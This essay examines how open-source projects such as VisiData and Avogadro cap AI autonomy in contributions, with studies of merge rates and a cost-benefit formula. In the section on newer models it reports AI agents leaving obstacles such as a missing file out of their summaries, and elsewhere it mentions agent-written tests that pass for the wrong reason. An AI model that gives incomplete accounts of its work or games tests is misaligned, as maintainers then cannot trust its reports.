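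Suppose a contributor finds that VisiData misreads files with blank lines at the top. She writes a fix of about 60 lines, including a twelve-line loop pasted from a chatbot. Consulting AI puts the change at level 1 or above, using AI-written code puts it at level 2 or above, and the loop in that code makes it level 3. It goes no higher because she wrote most of the code and no tool edited her files. She has to disclose the AI help and try the fix on a file with blank lines at the top, but she doesn't have to name the chatbot.

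If the twelve-line loop were the entire fix, AI would have written most of the code. The fix would then be at least level 5, and the person who pasted it would have to name the model. Small fixes can easily get high ratings because a few AI-written lines make up a large share of them.

Another contributor wants a command that exports selected rows as a text table. She describes it to Claude Code, rejects the agent's first design, and reads all 200 lines of the second. She can't follow one function, which calculates how wide Chinese characters appear on screen, so she tests it on several files instead. Using Claude Code puts the pull request at level 4 or above, and it is at least level 5 because the agent wrote most of the code. The function she doesn't understand raises it to level 6. It doesn't reach level 7 because she chose the design and read the code, so she hasn't left most of the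 decisions to the agent. If she later works out what the function does, the pull request drops to level 5, even if the code stays the same.

The mixed case is a pull request that lets VisiData open a new kind of file. The contributor writes 300 lines by hand and then has Claude Code write a 40-line file of tests. The tests pass, and she skims them for two minutes. Because she used Claude Code, the pull request is at least level 4. It isn't level 5, because she wrote most of the code and Pwanson specifically mentions tests as something that bots may write at level 4. He asks contributors who use an agent for a small section to note that section and the level that would otherwise apply. Her declaration would be something like "level 4 for the tests, otherwise level 0".

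This declaration is accurate but omits that the tests alone would be level 8, because AI wrote all of their code and she looked at it for a couple of minutes. If she had not looked at the tests at all, they would be level 9, and the combined pull request could still be declared level 4.

DimwitLabs' *AI-DECLARATION.md*, a format for declaring AI use in a repository, instead sets the overall level at the highest one present in any part. It has six named levels, from "none" to "auto". Applied to VisiData's numbers, its rule would put the mixed pull request at level 8. That is still within VisiData's cap, but a project with a cap of 6 would accept the pull request under Pwanson's method and refuse it under DimwitLabs' rule. The highest-part rule is safer if the maintainers worry about unread code, but it would also give 300 carefully handwritten lines the same rating as a change that nobody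 wrote by hand. With separate ratings for the code and the tests, the maintainer would know where to look.

### Where VisiData's scale changes what it measures

Up to level 5, VisiData's scale mostly measures how much of the code came from AI and how it got into the files. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the contributor understands all of the code, and levels 6 and 7 differ in who made the decisions about it. From level 7 to level 9, the scale measures how much attention the contributor gave to the result. Levels 9 and 10 differ in who started the work.

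Each time the scale changes what it measures, some contributions end up at odd levels. Someone who writes most of a patch and pastes in a long function that she doesn't understand is at level 3. Pwanson expects her to treat that function as her own, but the definition of level 3 includes no test of whether she can. Someone who lets an agent write everything and then studies it until she understands every line is at level 5. By Pwanson's general rule, the level 5 contribution gets the more sceptical reading, even though its contributor understands her submission better.

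Suppose an agent with standing instructions finds and fixes a bug that nobody had mentioned to it. Its owner then reads the whole fix, understands it, tests it and opens the pull request herself. The agent started the work unprompted, which suggests level 10, but the owner understands the fix, which suggests level 5. Level 5 seems the better answer, because Pwanson describes level 10 as involving no human attention and lets a person override a bot's default level.

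The cap avoids most of this problem because AI has done nearly all the work at both levels 8 and 9, and the difference is whether a person looked at the result before submitting it. If Pwanson had set his cap at level 4, the scale's mixture of variables would matter a great deal, because he would reject AI-written code that its contributor fully understood but accept pasted code that its contributor might not understand at all.

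### Avogadro's lower cap

The maintainer who set Avogadro's rule at first opposed AI-written code. In *Policy on AI / LLM Contributions*, a discussion on the project's forum, he explains that long pieces of C++ from chatbots were often flawed when he evaluated them, though single-line suggestions were somewhat better. He first proposed a traffic-light scheme, with green for line-by-line suggestions checked by a person and red for large-scale changes or whole chunks of code. He asked whether there should also be a yellow.

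He faced similar questions in his teaching, and he compared AI help to help from a friend. Asking a friend to fix an awkward sentence seems fine, asking for a paragraph is a problem, and asking for the whole paper is clearly unacceptable. Another participant had suggested a similar standard for code, that AI may help about as much as another person could with work submitted in one's own name.

He later adopted the numbered levels from Shapiro's article and settled on the policy "levels 0 and 1 are probably fine", which is now on the project's website. Level 0 covers autocomplete and pasted snippets. Level 1, which Shapiro calls the coding intern, adds fully reviewed boilerplate (routine code that differs little from one program to the next). Avogadro doesn't accept level 2, pair programming with AI, even though the person still reviews every line at that level.

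His reason is that scientific code has to be correct, and he names force fields, molecular dynamics, molecular surfaces and orbitals as areas that need substantial human work and review. A force field is a set of formulas and constants that estimates a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. If one of the constants is in the wrong unit, the program may still run and draw a believable molecule, and a chemist could publish results that depend on it. Some VisiData bugs are just as hard to notice, but a crash on an empty file is obvious to the first person who encounters it.

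Part of the argument for such a low cap is out of date. The maintainer tested Claude Opus 4.5 and found it good at boilerplate but bad at advanced mathematics and much of chemistry. Newer models are far better at mathematics. The danger of unnoticed errors depends less on which model wrote the code, because even a rare one in a force field can do serious harm.

Avogadro's cap also applies to code where the reason for it doesn't. Dialog boxes have the same limit as force fields, although an error in a dialog box doesn't corrupt anyone's chemistry. A contributor who pair-programs a settings window with AI exceeds the limit even if they review every line. The maintainers promise particular scrutiny for chemistry and mathematics, so in practice they may be more relaxed about the rest.

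Avogadro's policy doesn't tell contributors to declare a level, either. The maintainers reserve the right to reject anything that seems to be mostly AI-generated, and they rely on code review to catch it. This leaves the rating largely to the reviewer, whereas VisiData leaves it to the contributor. In the forum, the maintainer considered asking contributors to declare which tools and versions they used, what the prompt included, how they checked the answer and what they kept. One reason was that Avogadro's contributors become co-authors of scientific papers about the program. He was less concerned about small changes of unknown origin, since they are close to autocomplete anyway.

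### Does Avogadro count from 0 or from 1?

The policy page reproduces six short descriptions of Shapiro's levels, from autocomplete to the dark factory. In a text copy of the page, they are numbered 1 to 6, so the list has no level 0, although the rule mentions one.

Visitors to the page may not see the same numbers. Browsers usually number a list themselves, starting at 1 unless the page's code sets another starting point, and a text copy can lose that setting. A text copy of Willison's summary has lost it, and numbers the levels from 1 to 6 although Willison quotes Shapiro calling the last one level 5. Anyone working from the text alone could still conclude that level 1 is autocomplete, and so could an AI tool that fetches the page as text.

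Mistakenly counting the levels from 1 instead of 0 would lower Avogadro's cap by one step. Counting from 0, the project accepts the coding intern's boilerplate. If the count started at 1, the coding intern would be level 2, and the project would accept only autocomplete and pasted snippets. Level 0 would presumably mean no AI.

The forum discussion shows that the maintainer counts from 0. He wrote that Claude was good at levels 0 and 1, "particularly boilerplate", and boilerplate appears only in the description of the coding intern. His example of an acceptable request was "help me generate some Qt C++ code for a dialog", Qt being a toolkit for building windows and buttons.

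That example isn't on the policy page. The page has four others: asking AI to explain code or provide examples, discussing a high-level plan, getting help with code review, and asking for possible solutions to a bug. In three of the four, the maintainers add that people must implement the code themselves. In the forum, the maintainer had presented the plan, the code review and the debugging as things he might allow in addition to the dialog. Without the dialog, they look like the most that the policy allows. A contributor who reads only the page sees a level that allows AI to write boilerplate, followed by examples in which AI contributes no code.

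| Contribution to Avogadro | Counting from 0 | Counting from 1 | Going by the page's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person discusses a plan with a chatbot, then writes the code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A person pastes in a short snippet from a chatbot | Allowed | Allowed | Doubtful |
| AI writes a routine dialog, and a person reviews all of it | Allowed | Excluded | Apparently excluded |
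| A person and AI program as a pair, and the person reviews every line | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The dialog is the most important case because the maintainer explicitly approved it, yet a careful reader of the page could decide not to submit it. Avogadro's maintainers could fix this by restoring the example and naming the level next to its number, as in "up to level 1, the coding intern". Readers could then identify the level even if a copy of the page lost the numbering.

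Applying Avogadro's cap to the invented VisiData pull requests gives different results. The pasted loop is level 3 on VisiData's scale but level 0 on Shapiro's, because it is a snippet from a chatbot, so it is within Avogadro's numeric limit. The export command exceeds the limit because AI wrote most of the code and the contributor mainly reviewed it, which is Shapiro's level 3. Whether the mixed pull request is allowed depends on its tests. Avogadro might accept them as boilerplate if the contributor had reviewed them fully, but she only skimmed them.

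### Who else uses numbered levels

Other people have started to reuse VisiData's levels, though mostly to describe software rather than to limit contributions. *AI Contribution Level Disclosures & Badges* (shawnphoffman, 2026) offers a badge and notice for each level, which developers can copy into a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The notices become more alarming as the levels rise, from "Note" at levels 0 to 4 to "Caution" at levels 9 and 10.

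These badges rate an entire project, which is harder than rating one pull request. A project might contain ten years of handwritten code and one feature that an agent built last week, and a single number can't describe both. The level 6 notice also adds a warning that the software is a hobby project and not ready for serious use. Pwanson's definition has no such warning, and VisiData itself accepts level 6 contributions.

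A programmer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States made the levels readable by software. In a commit titled *feat: Add Visidata AI level data model to ASPECT*, Wohlgemuth added them to a data model and wrote a conversion into six broader classes of autonomy:

| VisiData levels | Wohlgemuth's class |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Manual |
| 2 and 3 | Machine-assisted |
| 4 | Human primary |
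| 5 and 6 | Machine primary |
| 7 and 8 | Human aware |
| 9 and 10 | Machine only |

The conversion loses the difference between understanding all of the code and understanding most of it. VisiData's cap still works because levels 8 and 9 fall into different classes, and a program could enforce it by refusing everything marked "machine only". A cap at level 5 would be impossible to express.

Two differences from the original could change a rating. Wohlgemuth lists IntelliSense, Microsoft's code completion, under level 2, whereas Pwanson allows traditional autocomplete at level 1. The data model also defaults to level 0, so a program that filled in missing ratings with the default would record an undeclared contribution as free of AI. Pwanson instead wants bots to assume level 9 or 10 unless a person has said otherwise.

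Numbered caps are much harder to find. Hora and colleagues describe three projects that grade AI involvement in three steps, but all three use the grades for disclosure. The maintainers of the assistant PicoClaw require every contributor to state whether a pull request is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. They built much of the program with AI and welcome all three kinds of contribution, but they expect contributors to have reviewed and validated even fully AI-generated code.

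The computer-vision library Kornia distinguishes human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated contributions. Its maintainers acknowledge that the boundary between the last two is fuzzy and promise not to penalise anyone over it. A project with a cap couldn't easily promise that, since it would have to reject contributions on the wrong side of the boundary. SHAP, a library for explaining the output of machine-learning models, has instructions for Claude to track its involvement as autonomous, assisted or advised.

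The PicoClaw and SHAP policies list their steps starting with the most AI involvement, while Kornia's starts with the least, so "level 1" would mean opposite things if someone numbered the steps.

None of the policies Hora and colleagues quote sets a numbered cap. Their sample favours popular projects, so smaller ones may have caps they didn't see, but VisiData and Avogadro are the only clear cases so far. VisiData's limit is quite common without a number. Hora and colleagues counted 26 policies that disallow autonomous agents as a defence against AI slop, and Pwanson does roughly the same at levels 9 and 10. Avogadro's limit is more unusual because it excludes even code that a person has reviewed line by line.

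Outside software, *AIL Badges* (Miessler, 2026) offers badges for a scale of AI influence from 0 to 5, which Miessler has used to label his own writing since 2023. Like most of the software scales, it describes what happened but sets no limit. The University of Tokyo's *Classifying and Indicating Permitted AI Use in Coursework* comes closer to a cap. Its codes S1 to S5 describe ways of using AI, and its codes T0 to T5 set how far along that range students may go. Teachers choose a label for each class and assignment, so a student's limit can vary between assignments.

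## Deciding whether to set a cap, and how high

Many projects probably don't need a cap. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or with a label. They found 1,786, in only 76 repositories. Half of the 76 had four or fewer, and the machine-learning library transformers and the Python library click together had 42 percent of the total. The search misses slop that maintainers close without marking, so the true number must be higher. The number of marked pull requests is also growing, from 62 in January 2026 to more than 320 in each of May, June and July. Still, a project that gets a few outside contributions a month can reasonably wait to set a cap until it has a problem.

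### Prohibit, set conditions or judge quality alone

Instead of setting a cap, a project can choose a simpler policy, either banning AI or ignoring it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, compared how 67 open-source projects choose among these options. They started from GitHub's 800 most-starred repositories, dropped those that weren't software, and read contribution guides, security policies, templates and agent instruction files for rules about generative AI. They found 37 projects this way, and another 30 by following links from those projects' rules to other projects' rules. The final set has 58 repositories and nine wider communities, such as foundations. They classified each project by the orientation that dominated its rules as of February 2026.

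| Orientation | Projects | What the maintainers ask | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | 14 | Should AI-generated work enter review at all? | QEMU, NetBSD |
| Admit under conditions | 40 | Has a person checked this and taken responsibility for it? | CloudNativePG, llama.cpp |
| Judge quality alone | 13 | Is this worth reviewing and maintaining, however it was made? | curl, Oh My Zsh |

Yang and colleagues deliberately looked for projects with AI rules, so their counts don't show how common each orientation is in open source. The categories also aren't sharp. Twenty-three projects mixed two orientations, and the researchers disagreed most often about whether a project belonged in the second or the third. They studied the content of the rules, not whether the rules work.

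A ban makes the most sense when maintainers worry about where code came from. The maintainers of QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, decline AI-generated contributions because the law on who owns such output is unsettled. The maintainers of the NetBSD operating system treat AI-generated code as "presumed to be tainted code". If a model has reproduced someone else's copyrighted function, the code may work perfectly, so a more careful review for bugs won't reveal the problem. A ban also spares maintainers from arguing about the same question in every pull request. But they lose good patches and exclude people who need AI to take part because of a language barrier or a gap in their technical knowledge.

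Setting conditions lets a project keep those contributors while making them responsible for checking their work. CloudNativePG's maintainers say they aim to shift "the burden of proof back to the contributor". Autoware's *AI contribution policy*, for a self-driving software project, shows how permissive such conditions can be. Many of its maintainers use coding agents every day, and contributors may let an agent work alone on their own computers for as long as they like, but they must personally review each item before the agent posts it. Among other conditions, they must also disclose substantial AI use, be able to explain any line without AI help, and answer reviewers themselves.

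Reviewers seem to think similarly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. They generally did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. They wanted the change to be limited, with a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code later. The paper calls whatever is missing "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply it. These are stated attitudes, though, and tired reviewers with many open pull requests may be less patient.

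Maintainers who judge contributions by quality alone doubt that AI needs its own rules. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a tool for configuring the command line, write: "We're not interested in policing tooling. We're interested in accountability." The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, apply the same licensing and quality obligations whether or not a contributor used AI. Policies like these don't require anyone to guess whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

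### The case against capping

Companies as well as maintainers support the objection to rules about tools. In *What should an AI policy actually govern?*, a guide for the software company Red Hat, Brooks (2026) puts human accountability ahead of bans on particular AI tools. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) describes offering the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production. He disclosed how he had used AI, and the project rejected the fix under its AI rules. His team has some 60 to 80 other improvements to Godot, and AI has made it easy to keep them in a private copy. He argues that such rules penalize honest contributors, since those who don't mention AI get through, and that useful fixes then never reach other users.

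This is a strong argument against a low cap like Avogadro's, which a contributor can exceed even after reading, understanding and testing every line. It is much weaker against a cap that excludes only unattended agents, because such a cap is already a rule about accountability. uv's rule and VisiData's level 8 limit let AI write everything as long as a person checks the result and answers for it, and de Icaza also asks for contributors who understand the problem, have tested the fix and can discuss it in review.

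Judging patches by quality alone is also difficult in practice, because maintainers have to spend time on a patch to find out how good it is. Oh My Zsh's maintainers call review the bottleneck. Maintainers can also no longer infer much in advance from signs of a contributor's effort. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) points out that AI has made patches easy to produce, along with the explanations, tests and replies that accompany them. A maintainer who has announced a cap can close an unattended agent's pull request without first working out whether the code is any good.

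General limits on contributions can do some of what a cap does without mentioning AI. Maintainers can require an approved issue before any large change or, like those of the monitoring tool Jaeger, restrict how many pull requests a newcomer may have open at once. Yang and colleagues seem right to warn that a project whose only problem is the volume of contributions may be creating AI rules it doesn't need. Excluding unattended agents is easy to justify because contributors give up so little, but a lower cap needs a more specific reason, and that reason should be one that will last.

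### Which reasons last as models improve

Robles and German collected the policies of 209 projects and recorded why 42 of them prohibit AI contributions. These reasons are also relevant to caps, because a cap is a partial prohibition. The last column below is a judgement about how each reason would change if models keep improving.

| Reason | Projects citing it, out of 42 | Effect of better models |
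|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' workload | 34 | Less time per change, but probably more changes |
| Wrong or poor code | 33 | Weakens |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | Little; depends mostly on the law and the training data |
| Certifying the right to submit the code | 15 | Little |
| Trust between people | 15 | Little |
| Training new contributors | 14 | May become stronger |
| Ethical objections to how companies build AI | 8 | Little |
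| Security flaws | 3 | Weakens |

Maintainers who set a cap because AI writes wrong code therefore need to revise it regularly. If they set it after testing a model from early 2026, they should test again, because the facts behind their decision have changed. This applies less to the Avogadro maintainers' fear that chemistry errors will go unnoticed.

Better models may not resolve copyright concerns, because a model can get much better at programming without anyone learning more about whose code it was trained on. New laws or court rulings could settle the matter even if models stopped improving. Many projects also ask contributors to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. Contributors who don't know where the code came from will find that hard to sign honestly, however good the code is.

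Newcomers are a harder case. Zig, a programming language, bans AI contributions partly because its maintainers see reviewing a first pull request as an investment in a person who might stay. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, is more permissive but forbids AI on issues labelled "good first issue", which its maintainers set aside for beginners to learn from. If an agent fixes one of these issues perfectly, a beginner loses a chance to learn in exchange for a small fix the project didn't urgently need, and this becomes more likely as agents improve.

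Accountability also remains a concern however skilled the agent is, because the maintainer still wants to know who will explain the change next year. If an agent is good enough to repair whatever breaks, the maintainers can run it themselves, with their own instructions, and have less need of strangers who send them its output.

Review time could rise or fall. Better code needs less correction, and AI can help with the reviewing. But even when the code is flawless, the maintainer has to decide whether the project wants the change. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, complain of thousand-line pull requests for features nobody asked for. As such features become easier to produce, maintainers will probably receive more of them.

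### How agent-written pull requests fare

In 2025, Li and colleagues collected 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents and found that maintainers of popular repositories accepted them less often than pull requests by humans. The models those agents used are now several generations old. Newer studies use larger collections and better comparisons, but their pull requests are often months older than the papers.

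*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) comes closest to measuring merge rates by autonomy level. It sorts agent pull requests by whether Git lists a person or an agent as each commit's author, who wrote the change, and as its committer, who added it to the history. The merge rate was 64.3 percent when the agent was the author and a person was the committer, about 48 percent when the agent was both, and about 82 percent when both were human. The gap persisted among pull requests with similar numbers of commits and within each agent that had enough data.

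This fits the idea that human attention improves a contribution but doesn't prove it. The middle group had only 336 pull requests. People may also choose to work on changes that already look promising, and a person's name on a commit doesn't show that they read the code.

Comparisons between agents and people can also mislead when they combine results from different repositories. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers files that set up servers and networks. Within the same repository, the merge rate for pull requests with an undisclosed agent was 4 percentage points below the human rate, and the rate for those with a disclosed agent was 10.4 points below. Across all repositories, however, maintainers merged 87.4 percent of pull requests with an undisclosed agent, 78.9 percent of human ones and 76.3 percent of those with a disclosed agent. The overall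 rate for undisclosed agents is probably higher because people use agents most in repositories that merge nearly everything. The agents' pull requests were also roughly four times as long as the human ones.

A merge doesn't guarantee that the change was useful, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software run faster. Maintainers merged 57 percent of those that were no longer open. The acceptance rate rose from 31–37 percent to 70 percent as the agent built up a track record in the repository, while tests and measurements made no detectable difference. The researchers then ran 30 of the merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't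 cover.

The evidence on review effort is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports slightly more discussion of agents' work and a longer wait before merging. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster on average, perhaps because they are narrower. Neither the number of comments nor the wait measures time spent reviewing, and a pull request can sit untouched for a week before a five-minute review.

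Much of the work of reviewing may also leave no trace. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 79.1 percent of 364 merged agent pull requests had no round of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. In the repositories covered by *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.63 percent of the reviewed agent pull requests had comments only from agents, and 8.08 percent only from people. When no person commented on a pull request, the maintainers may have read it silently or not at all.

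Size is a more reliable warning sign than authorship. The number of changed lines and files reflects the reviewer's workload, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-coded sample of rejected agent pull requests in which larger changes merged less often. Most rejections in that sample happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it duplicated other work, or its build or tests failed. A contributor could have caught the duplication and the failures before submitting.

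These studies don't isolate the case that worries maintainers most, a stranger's unattended agent, because the repository's own team ran many of the agents studied. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence about strangers. It uses data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 activity in 294 widely used repositories, then compares the forecast with what happened. Pull requests were 6.8 percent above the forecast, less than two extra per repository per week. The overall merge rate was only about 1 percent below the forecast, but the rate for people who contributed just once was 18.18 percent below. The method attributes every difference from the forecast to AI, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that contributions from unknown people have lost more value than contributions in general.

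### Node.js, SwiftTerm and the newest models

A cap on autonomy doesn't prevent every burdensome AI contribution. In January 2026 Matteo Collina, a member of the technical committee that steers Node.js, submitted a 19,000-line pull request that he had generated with Claude Code. Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, and much other software depends on it. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions from its core.

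Collina was known to the project, and a rule requiring someone to answer for the code would not have kept his out. The difficulty for reviewers was its size. At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour, one pass through 19,000 lines takes 47.5 hours, more than a working week. A size limit would have addressed that problem. Only a ban or a very low cap would satisfy petitioners who object to AI code on principle.

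De Icaza's experience with SwiftTerm, a library for displaying command-line terminals in other programs, is much more encouraging. He estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. Early on, he found a copy of his project in which someone had apparently told an agent to fix every open issue, and none of the fixes was worth merging. Over the past year, he writes, AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. People who used to send him bug reports now send detailed patches, and he values even the flawed ones as proof that a real user had a real problem.

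He also now runs patches through AI reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI, at his own expense, before reading them closely. The reviewers regularly find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace.

His account is good evidence against assuming that AI contributions are bad, but weaker evidence for accepting unattended ones. The patches he praises come from users who hit a problem and cared enough to send a fix. The one unattended agent he describes did poorly, though it used older models. He is an experienced programmer who knows a seven-year-old library very well. He acknowledges that larger projects with overstretched maintainers will struggle to review this way.

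METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work, and their length is the time they take a skilled person. This length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Agents can therefore handle most ordinary bug fixes. But they still fail half the time on the longest of these tasks, and maintainers often refuse changes for reasons that a checkable answer doesn't cover.

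A more capable agent may still report its work inaccurately. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI found that its new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks but, in two tests, more often failed to mention an obstacle such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's own coding agent greatly reduced the omissions. Suppose an agent can't run one of a project's tests because a data file is missing, and its confident summary doesn't say so. A contributor who reads only the summary will pass the omission on to the maintainer, while one who runs the test will notice the problem. This is a good reason for a cap to require contributors to try the change, even when the agent's code is usually right.

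### When a contribution costs more than it gives

LLVM's maintainers use the term "extractive contributions" for submissions that aren't worth the trouble. PROJ's *AI/LLM tool policy*, adapted almost directly from LLVM's by the maintainers of this map-coordinate software, describes how someone who sends in unreviewed AI output gets maintainers to do the design and review work for free. The policy's "golden rule" is that a contribution has to be worth more to the project than the time maintainers spend reviewing it. Autoware and the JavaScript tool webpack have adopted the same term.

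The term comes from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, which predates the current wave of AI. A contribution is extractive if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than it is worth to the project's producers. This definition doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the patch. The PROJ maintainers admit that they can't weigh the effort against the benefit objectively, and they leave the decision to whoever does the work.

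A little arithmetic still helps. Let *p* be the share of submissions at some autonomy level that the maintainers merge, *V* the maintainer hours that a merged change saves, and *r* the average hours they spend reviewing each submission, including the ones they reject. On average, each submission then gains the project

p × V − r

hours. Accepting submissions at that level pays when p × V is greater than r. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula works.

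| Submissions | p | V | r | Gain per submission | Hours saved per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 0.6 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.8 − 0.75 = 1.05 | 2.4 |
| High autonomy, few good enough | 0.15 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 | 0.9 |
| High autonomy, more good enough | 0.4 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 2.4 |

In the second row, reviewers spend less time per submission because they can quickly dismiss the worst ones, but the project still loses about three minutes on each. The project breaks even when the share of submissions it merges equals r divided by V, which is one in six with these numbers. If better models or more careful contributors raise that share to 0.4, the same autonomy level becomes clearly worthwhile.

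The last column matters when maintainers have more submissions than they have time to review. Low-autonomy work gains 1.05 hours per submission and the improved high-autonomy work gains 0.7, but both save 2.4 hours for each hour of review. A maintainer with ten hours a month for review would do equally well with either, so the larger gain per submission is no reason to set a cap that excludes the high-autonomy work.

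A cap can also change p and r, the numbers used to choose it. If contributors have to run an agent's patch before submitting it, some will find that it doesn't work and never send it, which raises p. Others will add the missing explanation, which lowers r. De Icaza's AI reviewers also lower r, but on the maintainer's side. To estimate p, a project is better off using its own last fifty or so outside pull requests than a published merge rate, because published rates combine pull requests from strangers with those from teams that run agents on their own code.

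The formula leaves out what happens after merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) studies the follow-up fixes that merged agent pull requests need, and cites a finding that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. Suppose each merged change in the table's last row later needs two hours of repairs. Its value falls from 3 hours to 1, and the average gain becomes 0.4 × 1 − 0.5, a loss of 0.1 hours. Averages also hide rare disasters, such as a merged security hole that harms users far more than it harms the maintainers.

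Other omissions favour a higher cap. V measures only maintainers' time, so a feature that users love but the maintainers would never have written adds nothing to it. The formula also leaves out the value of a rejected patch that reveals a real bug, and of a newcomer who submits three poor patches and becomes a maintainer two years later. The newcomer example is a reason to protect work people learn from, though, not to accept everything an agent sends. Copyright risk and annoyance are hard to convert into hours.

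Finally, V depends on what the maintainers could do without the contribution. If they can get the same patch by giving their own agent a one-line instruction, a stranger's version saves them minutes rather than three hours. Better models may therefore both raise p and lower V. A contribution is still valuable if it supplies something the maintainers' own agent couldn't, such as a clear account of a bug that appears only on the contributor's unusual hardware.

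### Different caps for different work

The three quantities also vary within a project, so a single cap may be too strict for some contributions and too loose for others. Maintainers already treat agents' work differently by type. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some pull requests without review, 69 percent of agents' test changes were merged unreviewed, compared with 41 percent of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25 percent of their bug fixes. For human pull requests, the rate was between 8 and 14 percent for every type.

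The table lists suggested caps for four kinds of work, using the four-step scale of human checking introduced earlier. On that scale, 0 means a full reading plus a trial, and 1 means a skim plus a trial.

| Contribution | Cost of a mistake | What the reviewer can check cheaply | Possible cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Misleads readers until someone corrects it | Most of it, by reading | 1 |
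| Tests | A useless test hides a later bug | Whether the test fails when the fix is removed | 1 |
| Core code | Wrong results, crashes or years of maintenance | Very little | 0 |
| Security report | Urgent work on a flaw that may not exist | Whether a working demonstration exists | 0 |

Documentation can have a looser cap because a maintainer who knows the program can often spot a false sentence at a glance, and following the instructions quickly exposes a command that doesn't exist. Tests need little design judgement, but agents can write tests that pass for the wrong reason. Autoware therefore requires contributors to confirm that each generated test fails without the change it is meant to test.

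For core code, the type of change matters too. Among the 209 projects that Robles and German studied, only the database DuckDB explicitly distinguishes bug fixes from new features. Its maintainers reason that a bug fix has a verifiable right answer, whereas a feature requires judgement about design. A project could follow them by letting people skim a small fix that has a good test, but requiring them to read anything larger in full.

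Even a very high V may not be enough, as security reports show. Maintainers investigate them urgently, and a false one can look like a real one until someone tries to reproduce it. Afroz and colleagues report that the share of valid submissions to curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws, fell from roughly one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Suppose, again for illustration, that a valid report is worth 40 hours and that each report takes three hours to investigate. The average report then gains the project about 3.7 hours if one in six is valid, but loses it an hour if one in twenty is. curl ended the bounty in January 2026, although its maintainers otherwise prefer to judge contributions without regard to the tool used to make them.

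Models have improved since those reports, and more AI-found flaws may now be real. Requiring a person to reproduce the flaw first works in either case, because it takes an honest reporter little effort and stops invented flaws early. The maintainers of llama.cpp ask for a working proof of concept for the same reason. Several projects that accept disclosed AI code, including the scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy, go further and refuse AI-written descriptions in issues, because a bug report has no automatic test to show whether the problem is real.

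Issues meant for beginners need a different kind of limit because their purpose is to teach. A newcomer can read and test an agent's entire fix without learning how to find the bug herself, so capping only unchecked work isn't enough. LLVM's rule therefore limits AI use on those issues even if the newcomer checks the code, though the project accepts checked AI code elsewhere.

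## Writing the rule

Maintainers who have chosen a cap must write it so that strangers can apply it to their own work. Most describe what a contributor may do with AI rather than give a level number, and their rules range from banning AI to allowing any use of it.

### From total bans to open doors

stb, a collection of small C libraries, has one of the strictest rules. Its maintainers refuse code and even bug reports that AI has reviewed or analysed, and they ask people not to use AI "in any way, shape, or form". Open Source Says No, a website that collects such bans, had 22 of them in November 2026. On VisiData's scale, which runs from 0 for no AI to 10 for an agent that picks its own work, stb's limit is 0.

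The maintainers of the browser engine Servo ban AI-generated content in code, documentation, pull requests, issues and comments. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a function and then writes the fix herself hasn't submitted generated content, so the ban caps autonomy at about level 1. The main reason for the ban, quoted in Willison (2025), is that AI tools make it easy to produce plausible code that the contributor hasn't understood or tested. When Servo contributors debated the draft in a 2024 pull request, one wanted to reword it around problems the project had actually had, such as generated code that made little sense. The published ban still covers all generated content, including code that works.

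The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, sets limits for each kind of tool. Contributors may let AI complete single lines that they would otherwise have written themselves. They may also paste in snippets of under 40 lines from a chatbot if they carefully review every line. The maintainers forbid agent-written pull requests.

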